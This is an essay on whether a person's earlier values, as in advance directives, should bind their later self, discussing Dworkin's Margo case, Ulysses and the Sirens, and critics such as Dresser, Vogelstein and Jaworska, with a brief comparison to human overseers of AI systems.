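# Whether a person's earlier values should bind their later self

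## What does it mean for an earlier self to bind a later one?

People sometimes decide in advance how others should treat them once their values or abilities have changed. A woman in good health may write that doctors should let her die if she develops dementia. A man with recurring mania may ask his psychiatrist to admit him during the next episode, whatever he says then. The person may later want something else, or no longer understand the instruction, and somebody has to decide whether to follow it. Philosophers often describe this as a conflict between an *earlier self* and a *later self*. The two are normally stages in one person's life; whether a severe enough change produces a second person is a separate dispute. Dementia makes the problem common. According to Milford's *Losing persons* (2025), more than 55 million people live with it, with 10 million new cases each year.

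### Margo and Ulysses

As a medical student, the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met a 55-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, known in the literature as Margo. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in seemingly random order, and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik had not expected much of such a life, yet he described her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In the longer passage that Milford reproduces, Firlik wonders whether her problems simply fail to reach the parts of her brain responsible for worry, and what remains of a person who loses old memories and cannot form new ones.

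Margo is famous for an instruction that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin invented in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asked readers to suppose that, while fully competent, she had signed a formal document directing that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, she should receive no treatment for any other serious illness, or even that someone should kill her as painlessly as possible. Later writers usually suppose that she has pneumonia, which oral antibiotics might cure. Her doctors must then choose between treating a woman who enjoys her life and following her earlier instruction. In this version Margo does not object to anything and probably has no opinion about the document, so the case for ignoring it rests on her evident contentment.

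In Homer's *Odyssey*, in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier listeners. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the men must first tie him hand and foot to the mast, and they must add more rope if he begs them to let him go. Ulysses repeats these instructions to the crew before the ship comes within earshot. When the Sirens sing, promising that whoever listens will leave a wiser man, he longs to hear more and orders the crew to untie him. Because his hands are tied, he signals with his eyebrows, as the notes in Dickinson College Commentaries, a scholarly edition of the Greek text, explain. Two of the men pull the ropes tighter. Once the song has faded, the crew take the wax out of their ears and untie him.

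Neither earlier self can bind the later one alone. Ulysses needs his crew and Margo needs her doctors, who must act against the wishes or the apparent good of the person in front of them. The crew's job is easier because wax protects them from the song that changes their captain's mind, and they can expect him to return to his senses and approve of what they did. Margo's doctors can see every day how content she is, and the earlier self who signed the document will not return to approve or object.

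### The vocabulary of law and medicine

An *advance directive* is a set of instructions that a person gives, while able to decide, about their medical care for a time when they cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* distinguishes two types. In one, the person only names a surrogate to decide for them. In the other, often called a living will, the person states wishes or principles, for example that doctors should not prolong their life in a persistent vegetative state. Porteri (2018), in *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, recommends that people with early Alzheimer's disease do both, so that a trusted relative or friend can adapt the written wishes to circumstances that nobody could describe beforehand.

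Philosophers have argued mostly about living wills. *Eudaimonia and well-being* notes that they focus on those in which a person refuses treatment in order to shorten life after dementia begins. Such directives were uncommon in the United States when Dresser (2004) surveyed the problem for the President's Council on Bioethics in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*. Relatively few patients had any directive, most directives only named a proxy, and the rest were usually too general to be much help in treatment decisions.

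A living will takes effect when the patient loses *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and make a particular decision. A person with that ability is *competent* to make the decision. Capacity varies with the task. Someone who can no longer run a complicated business may still be able to decide whether to stay at home or move to an institution.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, accepts this but thinks the right to run one's own life depends on what he calls competence in the overall sense, which is the broader capacity to see particular decisions as parts of a whole life organised around one's own convictions. On his account, a patient who is occasionally lucid but wants contradictory things each time does not have this capacity "periodically", because the ability to shape a continuing life must itself continue. A patient can therefore be competent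 in one sense but not the other. For example, a woman might understand perfectly well that an antibiotic will keep her alive, and want it, but still fail Dworkin's test.

*Precedent autonomy* is the claimed right to have one's past competent decisions followed after one can no longer decide. Dworkin defends this right only where the person actually made a decision, had circumstances like the present ones in mind, and did not change their mind while still competent. In a 1980 Massachusetts case, a family persuaded a judge to end a patient's treatment by arguing that he had been a vital man who loved physical activity and would not have wanted to live without it. Dworkin thinks such evidence of character may help show what is good for the patient, but has no bearing on his right to decide, because he had never made a decision about the matter. He concludes that precedent autonomy plays no part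 in the care of most people with dementia, because they never made a decision that met these conditions.

In a *Ulysses contract*, a person asks others to hold them to a present decision even if they later object. An ordinary living will need not include such a request, because someone who refuses in advance to be kept on life support in a vegetative state does not expect to object once in that state. A Ulysses contract is useful only when the person expects to resist, so the idea has been applied mainly in psychiatry, where some patients consent in advance to treatment they know they will refuse when ill.

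### How a surrogate is supposed to choose

The law has developed two standards for making decisions on behalf of patients who cannot decide for themselves. Under *substituted judgment*, which is based on respect for autonomy, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would want in the present circumstances if they had capacity. Under the *best interests* standard, which is based on beneficence, the surrogate asks what would be good for the patient. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding. A surrogate using substituted judgment will refuse the blood, while one who judges the patient's best interests by what most reasonable people would want will accept it.

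Courts have traditionally interpreted best interests in generic terms, such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities, mainly because they turn to the standard when they know little about the particular patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the concept itself does not require this generic reading. On any reasonable theory of well-being, part of what is good for people is getting what they care about, so a careful judgment of someone's best interests may be much like substituted judgment.

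The orthodox view, which the encyclopedia finds in the work of the bioethicist Dan Brock among others, arranges directives and the two standards in an order of priority:

1. If the patient left a directive with substantive instructions, follow it.
2. If there is no such directive, use substituted judgment, on the evidence of the patient's past decisions and values.
3. If that is impossible, because the patient was never competent or because nobody knows what the patient valued, use best interests.

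Doctors must let competent patients refuse treatment even when refusal is bad for them, so autonomy already comes before welfare. The orthodox view extends the same priority to people who used to be competent. Margo signed a directive, so on this view the procedure ends at the first step. Her doctors withhold the antibiotics, and nobody needs to ask whether she is enjoying her life.

Many people find that result hard to accept, and the history of the standards helps explain it. Directives and substituted judgment developed in law around patients who had lost consciousness, such as those in a persistent vegetative state. These patients have no present wishes or pleasures that could conflict with what they wanted before. Dementia and stroke often leave people conscious, with a smaller set of interests that may include gardening, music or the company of their family. The orthodox order was not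 designed for patients whose new interests conflict with their old ones.

Substituted judgment is also ambiguous in Margo's case, even if one sets the directive aside. The surrogate must imagine her with her capacity restored, but it is unclear which values she would then have. She would refuse the antibiotics if she had her former convictions, but would probably take them if she kept the attachments and pleasures of her present life and merely reasoned better about them. The orthodox reading relies on the former convictions. Carter argues that a surrogate should also count the patient's present settled dispositions, and that a directive should then give way in a significant range of cases.

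### Three questions that separate the cases

Margo and Ulysses often appear as examples of one problem, but they differ in ways that could easily change the answer. One difference is whether the later self can still decide competently. Dworkin illustrates its importance with a Jehovah's Witness who signs a refusal of blood, wanting others to hold him to it, but after an accident pleads for a transfusion when he is about to die. If the man is lucid, Dworkin would give him the blood. Dworkin would withhold it, despite the same document and the same plea, if the accident has deranged the man and he would be appalled on recovering to learn that he had received it.

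Dworkin presents Margo as no longer able to decide about life-saving treatment. Ulysses' competence is less clear. Homer describes him as overwhelmed by a wish but not confused. He knows where he is and who can free him, and he finds a way to give the order with his hands tied. He is arguably still competent if competence requires only understanding, but probably not if it also requires the ability to weigh what he understands, because he has heard that the Sirens mean death and now wants only to reach them.

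A second question is whether the earlier self foresaw the change and asked to be bound. Ulysses did both. Circe told him how he would behave, and he gave an order for exactly that situation. Margo foresaw dementia, but nothing in Dworkin's supposition implies that she foresaw being happy with it. Porteri, who believes that doctors should honour such directives, argues that directives written after an early diagnosis are better informed, because Alzheimer's disease has a fairly well-known course. But she concedes that people writing directives cannot take into account how they would feel when severely demented, because so little is known about how such patients feel. The request matters separately from the foresight, since most people hold opinions they would not want enforced against them ten years later. Without a request, an old opinion is at most evidence of what the person thought.

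It also matters whether the decision concerns the person's own life or other people's affairs. Dworkin defends people's right to decide the character of their own lives, and he admits that if dementia produced a new person, the earlier person's control over the patient would be paternalism, not autonomy. That right does not support an earlier decision about how to treat third parties either, so such a decision would need another justification, such as a reason to think it was better than the later one. Margo's directive concerns her own death, though it also affects her family and carers. Ulysses chiefly risks his own life, but as captain he might also have endangered his ship if he had got loose.

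The same questions apply to people who supervise artificial intelligence. An *overseer* is a person whose judgments developers use to train, evaluate or approve the behaviour of an AI system. On the first day of the job, an overseer might mark it as unacceptable for a system to finish a long task without stopping to ask permission, then approve the same behaviour after a year of daily work with AI. The first verdict is an *unexposed judgment*, one the overseer recorded before extended interaction with AI. The overseer may have learned when such systems can safely work alone, or may have grown used to behaviour they were right to reject, and may not be able to tell which. Usually, the overseer is fully competent, never asked anyone to enforce the first verdict, and makes decisions that mostly affect other people.

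| | Can the later self still decide competently? | Did the earlier self foresee the change and ask to be bound? | Whose affairs does the decision concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margo | No, as regards life-saving treatment | Asked, and foresaw dementia; may not have foreseen contentment | Mainly her own |
| Ulysses | Doubtful | Yes, in detail | Mainly his own |
| Overseer | Yes | Usually neither | Mainly other people's |

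Small changes to the stories would alter these entries. A patient in the early stages of dementia who still understands what an antibiotic is for would be closer to the overseer in competence. If the overseer had written on the first day that colleagues should distrust any later softening, the arrangement would have resembled the one Ulysses made with his crew, except that Ulysses had Circe to tell him what was coming.

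## Why should a past decision count once the person can no longer decide?

The orthodox order puts Margo's directive first on the assumption that her autonomy outlasts her competence. Dworkin gave an influential argument for that assumption in his 1986 paper and returned to it in *Life's Dominion*. He first asks, more generally, why anyone should respect a decision they believe is bad for the person making it. One can then ask whether the reason for respecting the decision still applies after the person has forgotten it or can no longer understand it.

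### Two views of autonomy

On the *evidentiary view*, people should be free to decide for themselves because each person generally knows their own interests better than anyone else. In practice, doctors and officials who think they know better are usually wrong. A rule that always lets people make such decisions therefore serves them better in the long run than one that lets others step in whenever they suspect a mistake.

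Dworkin objects that the right to autonomy also covers people who know they are acting against their own interests. Many smokers think smoking is bad for them, all things considered, and would prefer not to smoke, yet nobody may force them to stop. A patient may refuse a treatment she needs because it is scarce and she believes other people need it more. If these people have a right to choose as they do, the right cannot rest on the assumption that people choose what is best for them. A defender of the evidentiary view might answer that outsiders cannot reliably tell which smokers really want to stop, so a rule against interference is still safest. That answer does not work for the patient, who has good reasons for her refusal and says plainly that it is bad for her.

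On the *integrity view*, which Dworkin prefers, autonomy makes people responsible for shaping their own lives according to their character and convictions. Even an imprudent decision deserves respect as part of that larger project. People have the right to autonomy even if they are inconsistent, like someone who smokes but is otherwise fanatical about health, or if they largely waste their capacity to direct their lives by values they have chosen. But the right exists to protect that capacity, so a person who has lost it altogether no longer has a right to have present choices followed against their interests. They are still entitled to treatment in their best interests, which their preferences may help to identify.

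On both views, then, a patient with severe dementia does not have this right over her present wishes, but the views differ on whether her past decisions should count. Dworkin concedes that on the evidentiary view the case for following her past choice is very weak, because people are not the best judges of what will be good for them in circumstances they have never encountered, when their preferences will have changed. A woman who signs a directive at 50 is guessing about her life at 80, while her nurses can see what that life is like. On the integrity view, autonomy protects the directive because it is a judgment about the character of her whole life. If she could not decide how others will treat her after she loses competence, she would lose control over part of the life she is trying to shape.

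Much therefore depends on the integrity view. The example of the smokers does not prove that view, because it shows only that autonomy must have some value besides helping people get what is good for them. In a reply to Dworkin summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin finds part of that value in exercising one's own will, which many people with dementia can still do.

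### The Jehovah's Witness cases

Someone could accept the integrity view and still think that the right to autonomy covers only a person's present decisions. Dworkin tests this idea with three versions of a case about a Jehovah's Witness whose document forbids doctors to give him blood, even if his resolve weakens and he asks for it.

In the first version, the man is competent when he pleads for the transfusion, and Dworkin would give it to him. Two explanations of why the plea cancels the document fit this case equally well. The first is that the document was only ever evidence of what the man wants, and the plea is better evidence. If so, precedent autonomy is an illusion, because past decisions have no authority of their own. The second is that the plea is a new exercise of autonomy, and ignoring it would mean treating the man as no longer in charge of his life.

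The two explanations give different results in the second case, where the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also left the man deranged and demanding blood. If only present wishes matter, doctors should give it to him, because he now wants it, whereas a sleeping patient can still be said to object to a treatment. If only a fresh autonomous decision can cancel his earlier refusal, doctors should withhold the blood, because he cannot make one. Dworkin accepts the second explanation, since he would withhold blood from a deranged man who would later be appalled to have received it.

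In the third version, the man is lucid and finds at the critical moment that he wants to live, although everyone is confident that he will be appalled by his decision tomorrow. Dworkin would give him the blood. The deranged man would also regret a transfusion, so future regret cannot explain why only the lucid man should receive one. The difference is that the lucid man can still change his mind. The deranged man's predicted regret is relevant only because it confirms that he had not changed his mind while he was competent to do so.

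This requires a plea made out of weakness to count as autonomous, and Dworkin accepts that at least some do. A man who gives in to temptation still has the general capacity to live by his convictions, while a man with severe dementia has lost it. Sun's *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (2025) supports letting the lucid man change his mind. Sun argues that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity. The Witness is revoking a refusal, but if control over one's body is what matters, it is hard to see why he should be free to revoke consent but not a refusal.

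Dworkin derives precedent autonomy from these cases, along with its condition that the person must not have changed their mind while still in charge of their own life. Margo's contentment is not a change of mind in this sense. Even if she begged for the antibiotics, the document would still stand.

The proviso is easier to apply to a sudden accident than to a disease that develops over years. Dworkin thinks a mildly demented person still has the right to make her own decisions if her choices are reasonably stable and reasonably continuous with her earlier character, so she could presumably still revoke a directive. But he adds that a patient has "perhaps" lost the necessary capacity if her choices are radically discontinuous with her earlier values. Taken strictly, this would make some directives almost impossible to revoke in early dementia, because giving up a deeply held conviction is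 a radical discontinuity. Healthy people lose their faith or convert to a new one without being judged incompetent. Dworkin's proviso offers real protection only if doctors can assess a patient's competence without asking whether she still agrees with what she signed.

### Austere consequences and actual decisions

Dworkin admits that his argument has "austere consequences". Many people would be outraged if doctors let a patient die who pleads for treatment and very much wants to live, just because she signed a document years earlier. Dworkin nevertheless holds that her right to autonomy unambiguously requires doctors to let her die. Doctors may find themselves unable to deny her, or may think it inhumane to refuse any plea for life, and he does not rule out treating her for such reasons. But he insists that treating her would violate her autonomy and should not be described as respecting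 her wishes. His argument therefore leaves open whether doctors must always follow the directive, since something else might matter more than autonomy.

Few patients would face this result, because most never made the kind of decision that precedent autonomy requires. Dworkin requires an actual decision because, on the integrity view, autonomy lets people construct their own lives but does not let relatives finish a life in whatever way they find most consistent with its earlier part. He even thinks it somewhat misleading to treat substituted judgment as a separate standard from best interests, since speculation about what a patient would have decided is only evidence of her best interests. He therefore gives directives the same priority as the orthodox order does but, unlike its defenders, denies that surrogates also respect a patient's autonomy when they reconstruct a decision she never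 made.

In *Decisionmaking at the End of Life*, Francis (2001) argues for a scale instead of this sharp line. The clearer a past choice is, the more it should count, and very strong interests grounded in the patient's present experience should override less clear evidence of what she chose. Margo's formal document would carry great weight, while a remark over dinner about never wanting to end up in a nursing home would carry little. This is a sensible way to handle doubt about what somebody decided, but it does not explain why even a perfectly clear decision should have authority over a patient who no longer shares the values behind it.

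### Interests that outlast the wish

So far, following Margo's directive seems to sacrifice her welfare to her autonomy. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin argues that following it may also be better for her. His argument uses a distinction, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between experiential and critical interests. *Experiential interests* are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying oneself and not being bored. *Critical interests* are interests in what one values becoming a reality, whether or not one experiences the result. A parent has a critical interest in their child's success, and a sailor may have one in the preservation of his beautiful wooden boat.

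Past experiential interests give nobody a reason to act now. There is no point in giving an adult the dolls she loved as a child if she would no longer enjoy them. But Dworkin thinks it makes sense to look after a sailor's boat for his sake even after he has died. Similarly, doctors could serve a woman's past interest in avoiding what she saw as the indignity of dementia, even though she no longer understands that interest and will feel no satisfaction when they do.

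The boat example does not show that this interest is more important than her present enjoyment. For that, Dworkin relies on the claim that people's most important interests are the ones they have autonomously defined for themselves. He holds that these remain the patient's interests as long as she is still the same person, even if she can no longer take an interest in them. On this view, letting Margo die could be both what she chose and what is best for her.

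Vogelstein, in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, points out that this argument has to exclude many theories of well-being. Hedonists measure well-being by pleasure and pain, and Margo's death would bring her no pleasure. Other philosophers measure it by satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which following the directive would not increase. Some desire theorists count the fulfilment of a desire only if the person still has that desire when it is fulfilled. Even someone who believes in critical interests must show that they outweigh the patient's interest in continuing a happy life. Vogelstein thinks many people will find it implausible that such a patient would be better off dead. He adds that if following a directive meant a year of unrelenting agony before death, the patient's experiential interests would surely outweigh her critical ones. This shows that critical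 interests do not always take priority, but it does not settle Margo's case, because she would lose a pleasant life without enduring such agony.

The boat example also has another possible interpretation. Vogelstein suggests that people may owe the dead a kind of respect that has nothing to do with autonomy. For instance, desecrating a grave seems wrong even if the dead person had no wishes about it. Somebody might look after the sailor's boat out of this kind of respect, without thinking it benefits him.

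### Rhoden on choices and Davis on preferences

In *The Limits of Legal Objectivity* (1990), the legal scholar Nancy Rhoden defended directives without relying on a theory of well-being. She was replying to Rebecca Dresser and John Robertson, who wanted doctors to decide by the incompetent patient's current interests. According to Rorty's summary in *Reading SAL Week 7*, a set of university course notes, Rhoden argues that a living will is poor evidence of what an incompetent patient prefers but works well when treated as an actual choice. On this view, it is more like a will that disposes of property, and others have a prima facie duty to honour it, one that holds unless weightier considerations defeat it.

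Rhoden argues that choices about the future cannot be separated from choices about the present. She draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that the idea of a "merely present self" has no clear content if we think of a person as a moral agent, because who people are now depends on how they envisage their future. If directives had no authority, doctors could transfuse a Jehovah's Witness as soon as he became incapacitated, even if he had signed his refusal the day before. In another of Rhoden's examples, pregnancy is worsening a woman's terminal disease. She refuses an abortion because she wants to leave a child behind, records this in a directive, and then loses capacity. Her decision was not about her own comfort, so it seems wrong to set it aside just because she can no longer make it.

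These examples are persuasive, but neither case is quite like Margo's, because nothing in them implies that the Witness or the pregnant woman has come to enjoy a new kind of life that the directive would end. One could honour both of their directives and still give Margo her antibiotics. Rhoden shows that loss of capacity does not by itself cancel a choice, which leaves open whether something that happens afterwards could. According to Rorty, Rhoden also accepts that duties to other people or the irrationality of a choice can justify overruling it, and that preferences a person merely expressed deserve less unconditional respect than a directive does.

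The philosopher John K. Davis addresses a difficulty that remains even if a directive is a choice. In *The Concept of Precedent Autonomy* (2002), he asks whether respect for autonomy extends to preferences that a patient formed before losing capacity. If a preference no longer belongs to the patient, it is unclear how acting on it respects her. Davis answers in a 2004 article that people can respect a wish long after someone held it, just as they can celebrate an event long after it happened. He thinks former preferences usually seem irrelevant only because current ones have replaced them. In an example from Vogelstein, a man who used to want to attend every Red Sox game now prefers to watch occasionally on television or be with his family. Margo has no competent preference to replace her old one.

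Davis gives special importance to what he calls a *resolution preference*, a preference about which of two conflicting preferences should prevail. Someone may form one before losing competence, for example by deciding that her refusal of treatment should prevail over any later wish to live. It can also come after a person gains competence, as when a child who hates going to the dentist grows up to approve of having had to go. Davis holds that respecting autonomy in such cases means following the resolution preference, no matter when the person has it.

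This gives a clear answer when someone foresaw the conflict. But a woman who signed a directive because she expected dementia to be miserable has ranked death above misery without saying how she would rank it against contentment. A resolution preference can also disappear along with the values that produced it, so Davis must explain why it would still have authority. He can answer that the patient can no longer form a competent preference to replace it. That answer works only if a former preference keeps its authority until something replaces it, which critics of precedent autonomy deny.

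### Must the person still hold the attitude?

Vogelstein, one of those critics, argues that respecting someone's autonomy requires others to honour only the desires that person currently and competently holds, giving priority to the strongest where they conflict. He imagines Jane, a happy patient with severe dementia who once fiercely valued her independence and signed a directive much like Margo's. She now has no trace of those values and no competent desire for or against treatment. In Vogelstein's view, autonomy then has no bearing on whether to treat her, and doctors should consider other things, such as her welfare. He stresses that this affects relatively few directives. Patients who are unconscious or delirious, and many with moderate dementia, still have the values behind their instructions, even if they cannot express them. Rhoden's Witness would therefore still be protected after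 he passed out.

The deranged Witness looks like a counterexample, since he demands blood and shows no sign of his faith. Vogelstein replies that the man's conviction is dormant rather than lost, as people's desires are while they sleep, and that nothing else reasonably explains why it returns when he recovers. Vogelstein thinks withholding the blood would be wrong if the conviction really had vanished and then reappeared by coincidence, because the man would in effect have renounced his religion.

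This reply considerably weakens Dworkin's argument. Dworkin compared his account with one that counts any present wish, even a deranged one. Vogelstein counts only competent wishes, so if a plea made out of weakness is competent, he can agree with Dworkin that doctors should give blood to the two lucid Witnesses and withhold it from the deranged one. The two disagree only when a conviction has gone for good, as Jane's has, and that happens in none of the Witness cases. To extend precedent autonomy to Jane, Dworkin has to rely on the integrity view itself.

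Vogelstein also offers a counterexample. On Monday Jim orders a car in blue, which symbolises for him all that is good and holy. On Tuesday a rare illness permanently destroys his colour vision, along with all his colour concepts and memories. The dealer rings Jim's wife, Anne, who must confirm the special paint that night or lose the chance. Vogelstein thinks Anne clearly would not violate Jim's autonomy by letting the dealer use another colour. Davis cannot explain this by saying that a new desire has replaced the old one, because Jim has no new desire. If Jim's former desire has no authority, Vogelstein sees no reason why Jane's should.

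Dworkin can answer that Jim never decided what should happen if he lost the concept of blue. Vogelstein therefore considers a version in which Jim foresaw the illness and asked for a blue car regardless. He doubts that this changes anything, since whether a former desire counts should not depend on its object. He also suspects that people who side with Jim's instructions are biased because they want their own directives followed. Neither point is decisive. On the integrity view, autonomy protects decisions, and a decision made for a foreseen situation is more than a desire with a different object. People could also be biased the other way if they imagine themselves as the contented patient whose doctors withhold antibiotics.

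Jane also differs from Jim in that she cannot release anyone from her instructions by making a new decision. Vogelstein says Jim would answer that he did not care if someone asked whether he wanted a blue car, and Dworkin could accept that answer as a new decision by a man who is still in charge of his life. Vogelstein tries to remove this difference by supposing that Jim also cannot understand the idea of a former desire, and so cannot be indifferent to one. This makes the two cases more alike, but intuitions about such a strange disability, and about the colour of a car, are weak evidence for deciding whether a patient should live.

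Vogelstein accepts that respect for persons may require doctors to give some weight to what Jane used to want. But he denies that her former wishes have the special force of a competent patient's refusal, which doctors must accept even when it is bad for the patient. On his account, doctors should give Jane the antibiotics.

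## Can a patient's present contentment outweigh the earlier wish?

Vogelstein denies that a lost conviction has authority, but that does not settle how much the patient's present life should count. Other critics of Dworkin appeal to what the patient enjoys, still values or chooses. They would all usually give Margo antibiotics, but their reasons can lead to different decisions as dementia gets worse.

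### Decisions affect only the present and future

Dresser argued in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, seven years before *Life's Dominion*, that people judge what makes life worth living by the abilities and activities they have at the time. Illness often changes that judgment. A competent patient can take the change into account in her next decision, but once she loses capacity, her recorded preference stays the same even if her interests change. She also can no longer value having exercised a right to decide. Dresser concludes that following the old preference brings her no benefit now and may harm her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument, a surrogate can affect only how the patient's life goes from now on. It may be unfortunate that her past interests went unfulfilled, but nobody can remedy that.

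Dresser therefore wants doctors to serve the patient's *present best interests*, which depend on what she can still experience and do. A permanently comatose patient's only interest is in regaining consciousness, so treatment benefits her very slightly, because the diagnosis might be wrong or somebody might find a cure. A barely conscious patient also has interests in comfort and freedom from pain. Someone who can still respond to people and objects has an interest in doing what she enjoys. But Dresser thinks it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairments.

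This standard can also favour stopping treatment. In its 1985 *Conroy* decision, the New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that doctors should not withdraw life-sustaining treatment from a patient in severe pain who had earlier wished to stay alive despite any pain. Dresser would let the present pain count against that wish. Precedent autonomy may appeal to people because it protects patients from unwanted treatment, but if it covers requests as well as refusals, it can also commit a suffering patient to more treatment.

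Dresser (1995) replied to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia*, concluding that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Carter reports two of her reasons. One is that Margo could not have known, before she had dementia, how it would feel or what therapies would be available. The other is that many people take life one day at a time and do not sharply separate their most important projects from what they enjoy. Dworkin's division between critical and experiential interests does not describe these people well.

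Neither reason defeats every directive. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) imagines a woman called Rupina who was well informed about Alzheimer's disease when she refused treatment for any potentially fatal condition. She understood that the disease progresses slowly and that her refusal might substantially shorten her life. People who take life one day at a time are probably less likely to write such a directive, so the directives that doctors see may come mostly from people with the settled convictions that Dworkin describes.

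Dresser's claim about time would apply even to them. Dworkin can answer that people can still satisfy some past interests, for example by looking after the dead sailor's boat. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) gives an example closer to dementia. It seems possible to harm a man by destroying the manuscript of his last book, even if he can no longer remember or appreciate it.

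Hawkins reaches a conclusion like Dresser's by arguing that something can benefit a person at a given time only if they respond positively to it then, or would do so if they knew about it. On this view, a man whose friends secretly despise him is worse off even if he never finds out, because he would mind if he did. But a contented patient who no longer shares the values behind her directive would not welcome its enforcement even if she knew about it, so enforcing it does her no good.

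Franklin-Hall objects with the story of Jay, who abandoned his family and now wants his daughter to forgive him. She forgives him in a voicemail, but he is so ill that hearing it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Franklin-Hall thinks her forgiveness may still have been good for him, because his illness kept him from responding as himself. This is a good reason to ignore a passing mood, but it applies less well to dementia. Jay presumably still wanted forgiveness despite his misery, whereas nothing suggests that Margo has a hidden wish to die that would return if she felt better.

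### Values that outlast memory

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts most of Dworkin's framework but denies that dementia leaves people with only experiential interests. She thinks many patients still have some capacity for autonomy and can still form critical interests.

Dworkin describes that capacity as the ability to act from genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. In her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska points out that this combines two abilities, holding values and putting them into practice. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second while leaving the first. A patient may still believe that she should help others but be too confused to work out how. One woman Jaworska discusses took part in research on the disease, explaining that she could have refused but would do it if it could help her and other people.

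Carter lists three features that distinguish values of this kind from mere desires. People think their values are correct, connect them with their self-worth, and care about realising them whether or not they experience the result. Someone can want a biscuit without thinking it would be a mistake to stop wanting one. The research volunteer probably thought it was right to help, and she wanted the research to be useful, not just to enjoy the outing. She could hold this value without any view of her life as a whole.

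Dworkin gives a patient's earlier wishes authority once she can no longer run her life by her own convictions, but Jaworska does so only once the patient no longer values anything. Many patients with moderate Alzheimer's disease fall between these two thresholds. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman who valued independence above everything was adamant that nobody should prolong her life if she developed the disease. She has now lost her commitment to independence but still values her family. Dworkin would follow her earlier decision, while Jaworska would base the decision on her family ties and expect a surrogate to help her act on them. Jaworska believes that Margo, too, can still find things important. Firlik's short description shows that Margo was happy, but gives little evidence of whether she took pride in her painting or thought it worth doing.

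Jaworska's view can also support letting a patient die. Franklin-Hall quotes her example of Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had considered it completely unacceptable to withhold life-saving treatment for any reason. As Alzheimer's disease damaged his capacity for complex reasoning, most of his religious beliefs faded. He was grieving for his wife and said he was ready to die. If present values have authority, his surrogate must take that wish seriously, despite his earlier beliefs. People who would save Margo because her old convictions have gone should be equally willing to set aside Mr. O'Connor's.

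Carter suggests that Dworkin could reply to Jaworska that patients with dementia have values, but not *genuine* ones, just as someone who takes a powerful hallucinogen may express convictions that are not really their own. The comparison is weak, because a person who has taken a drug usually recovers and can disown what they said, but Margo will not recover from dementia.

Franklin-Hall gives a better reply, arguing that people revise their values only if they can understand and appreciate what they are giving up. A person who loses their faith can usually explain what once attracted them to it, so others can reasonably ask why they changed their mind. If Mr. O'Connor no longer understands his religion, nobody can reasonably ask him that. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who wrote that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". On this view,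 a value that a person never revised remains one of their interests, alongside whatever they have come to value since.

Franklin-Hall also points out an odd consequence of a single threshold. In later work, Jaworska lowered hers from valuing to caring, a lasting pattern of emotional concern that requires no judgment about what is good. He imagines Ms. Bell, who once thought it important to keep certain heirlooms in the family but now enjoys giving them to neighbours. At 85 she still cares about making people happy, but by 88 she no longer cares about anything. On Jaworska's later view, Ms. Bell's old interest in the heirlooms would disappear at 85 and return at 88. Jaworska could answer that former values matter only when a patient has no present ones. But it is hard to see why they would matter at 88 if they had stopped mattering entirely at 85.

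Franklin-Hall prefers to count both sets of values and, where they conflict, to imagine the person just before her impairment. She observes her later self, sympathises with that self's concerns, and knows that she will soon become that self. The surrogate asks what she would want, knowing this. This gives the earlier self information that Dresser says she lacked, but leaves the final judgment to her. It may not settle Margo's case, because a woman who finds dementia degrading might change her mind after seeing how happy she will be, or might be horrified that it will not bother her. Franklin-Hall sets aside decisions about life and death, and his argument is more persuasive about heirlooms and privacy than about whether to give antibiotics.

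### Choices without a plan of life

Dworkin and Jaworska both base autonomy on values, although Jaworska requires much less of them. Shiffrin's 2004 reply to Dworkin requires only the exercise of will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as control over one's experiences through one's own choices. A patient who wants to sit in the garden need not believe that doing so is right or that it expresses her character. As long as she can form preferences and make choices, there is a reason to protect her exercise of that ability. *Advance decisions in dementia*, a 2019 paper in medical ethics, similarly argues that patients keep some right to present autonomy because of the "sense of liberty" it gives them.

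A defender of Dworkin can accept that such choices matter but insist that acting on one's values matters in an altogether different way, so a preference should give way when it conflicts with a conviction. That seems too strong as a general rule. A woman who once valued elegance may now prefer to wear the same old cardigan every day, and few people would take it from her to honour her earlier standards. The reply is more plausible when the earlier conviction was deep and the later choice is trivial. But doctors who follow Margo's directive end every choice she might still make, even if each one is trivial.

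It can also be unclear what a patient has chosen. Dresser describes Earle Spring, a 78-year-old man with dementia. In 1980, a Massachusetts court allowed his family to stop his dialysis. He had sometimes physically resisted the procedure, so staff had to sedate him heavily. Yet according to media reports, he had told his nurses that he wanted to live. Anyone trying to respect his will would have to decide whether he was rejecting life on dialysis or just the discomfort of a procedure he did not understand. Shiffrin gives a reason to listen to him, but interpreting what he wants requires some understanding of his more settled preferences.

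### What would Margo disown?

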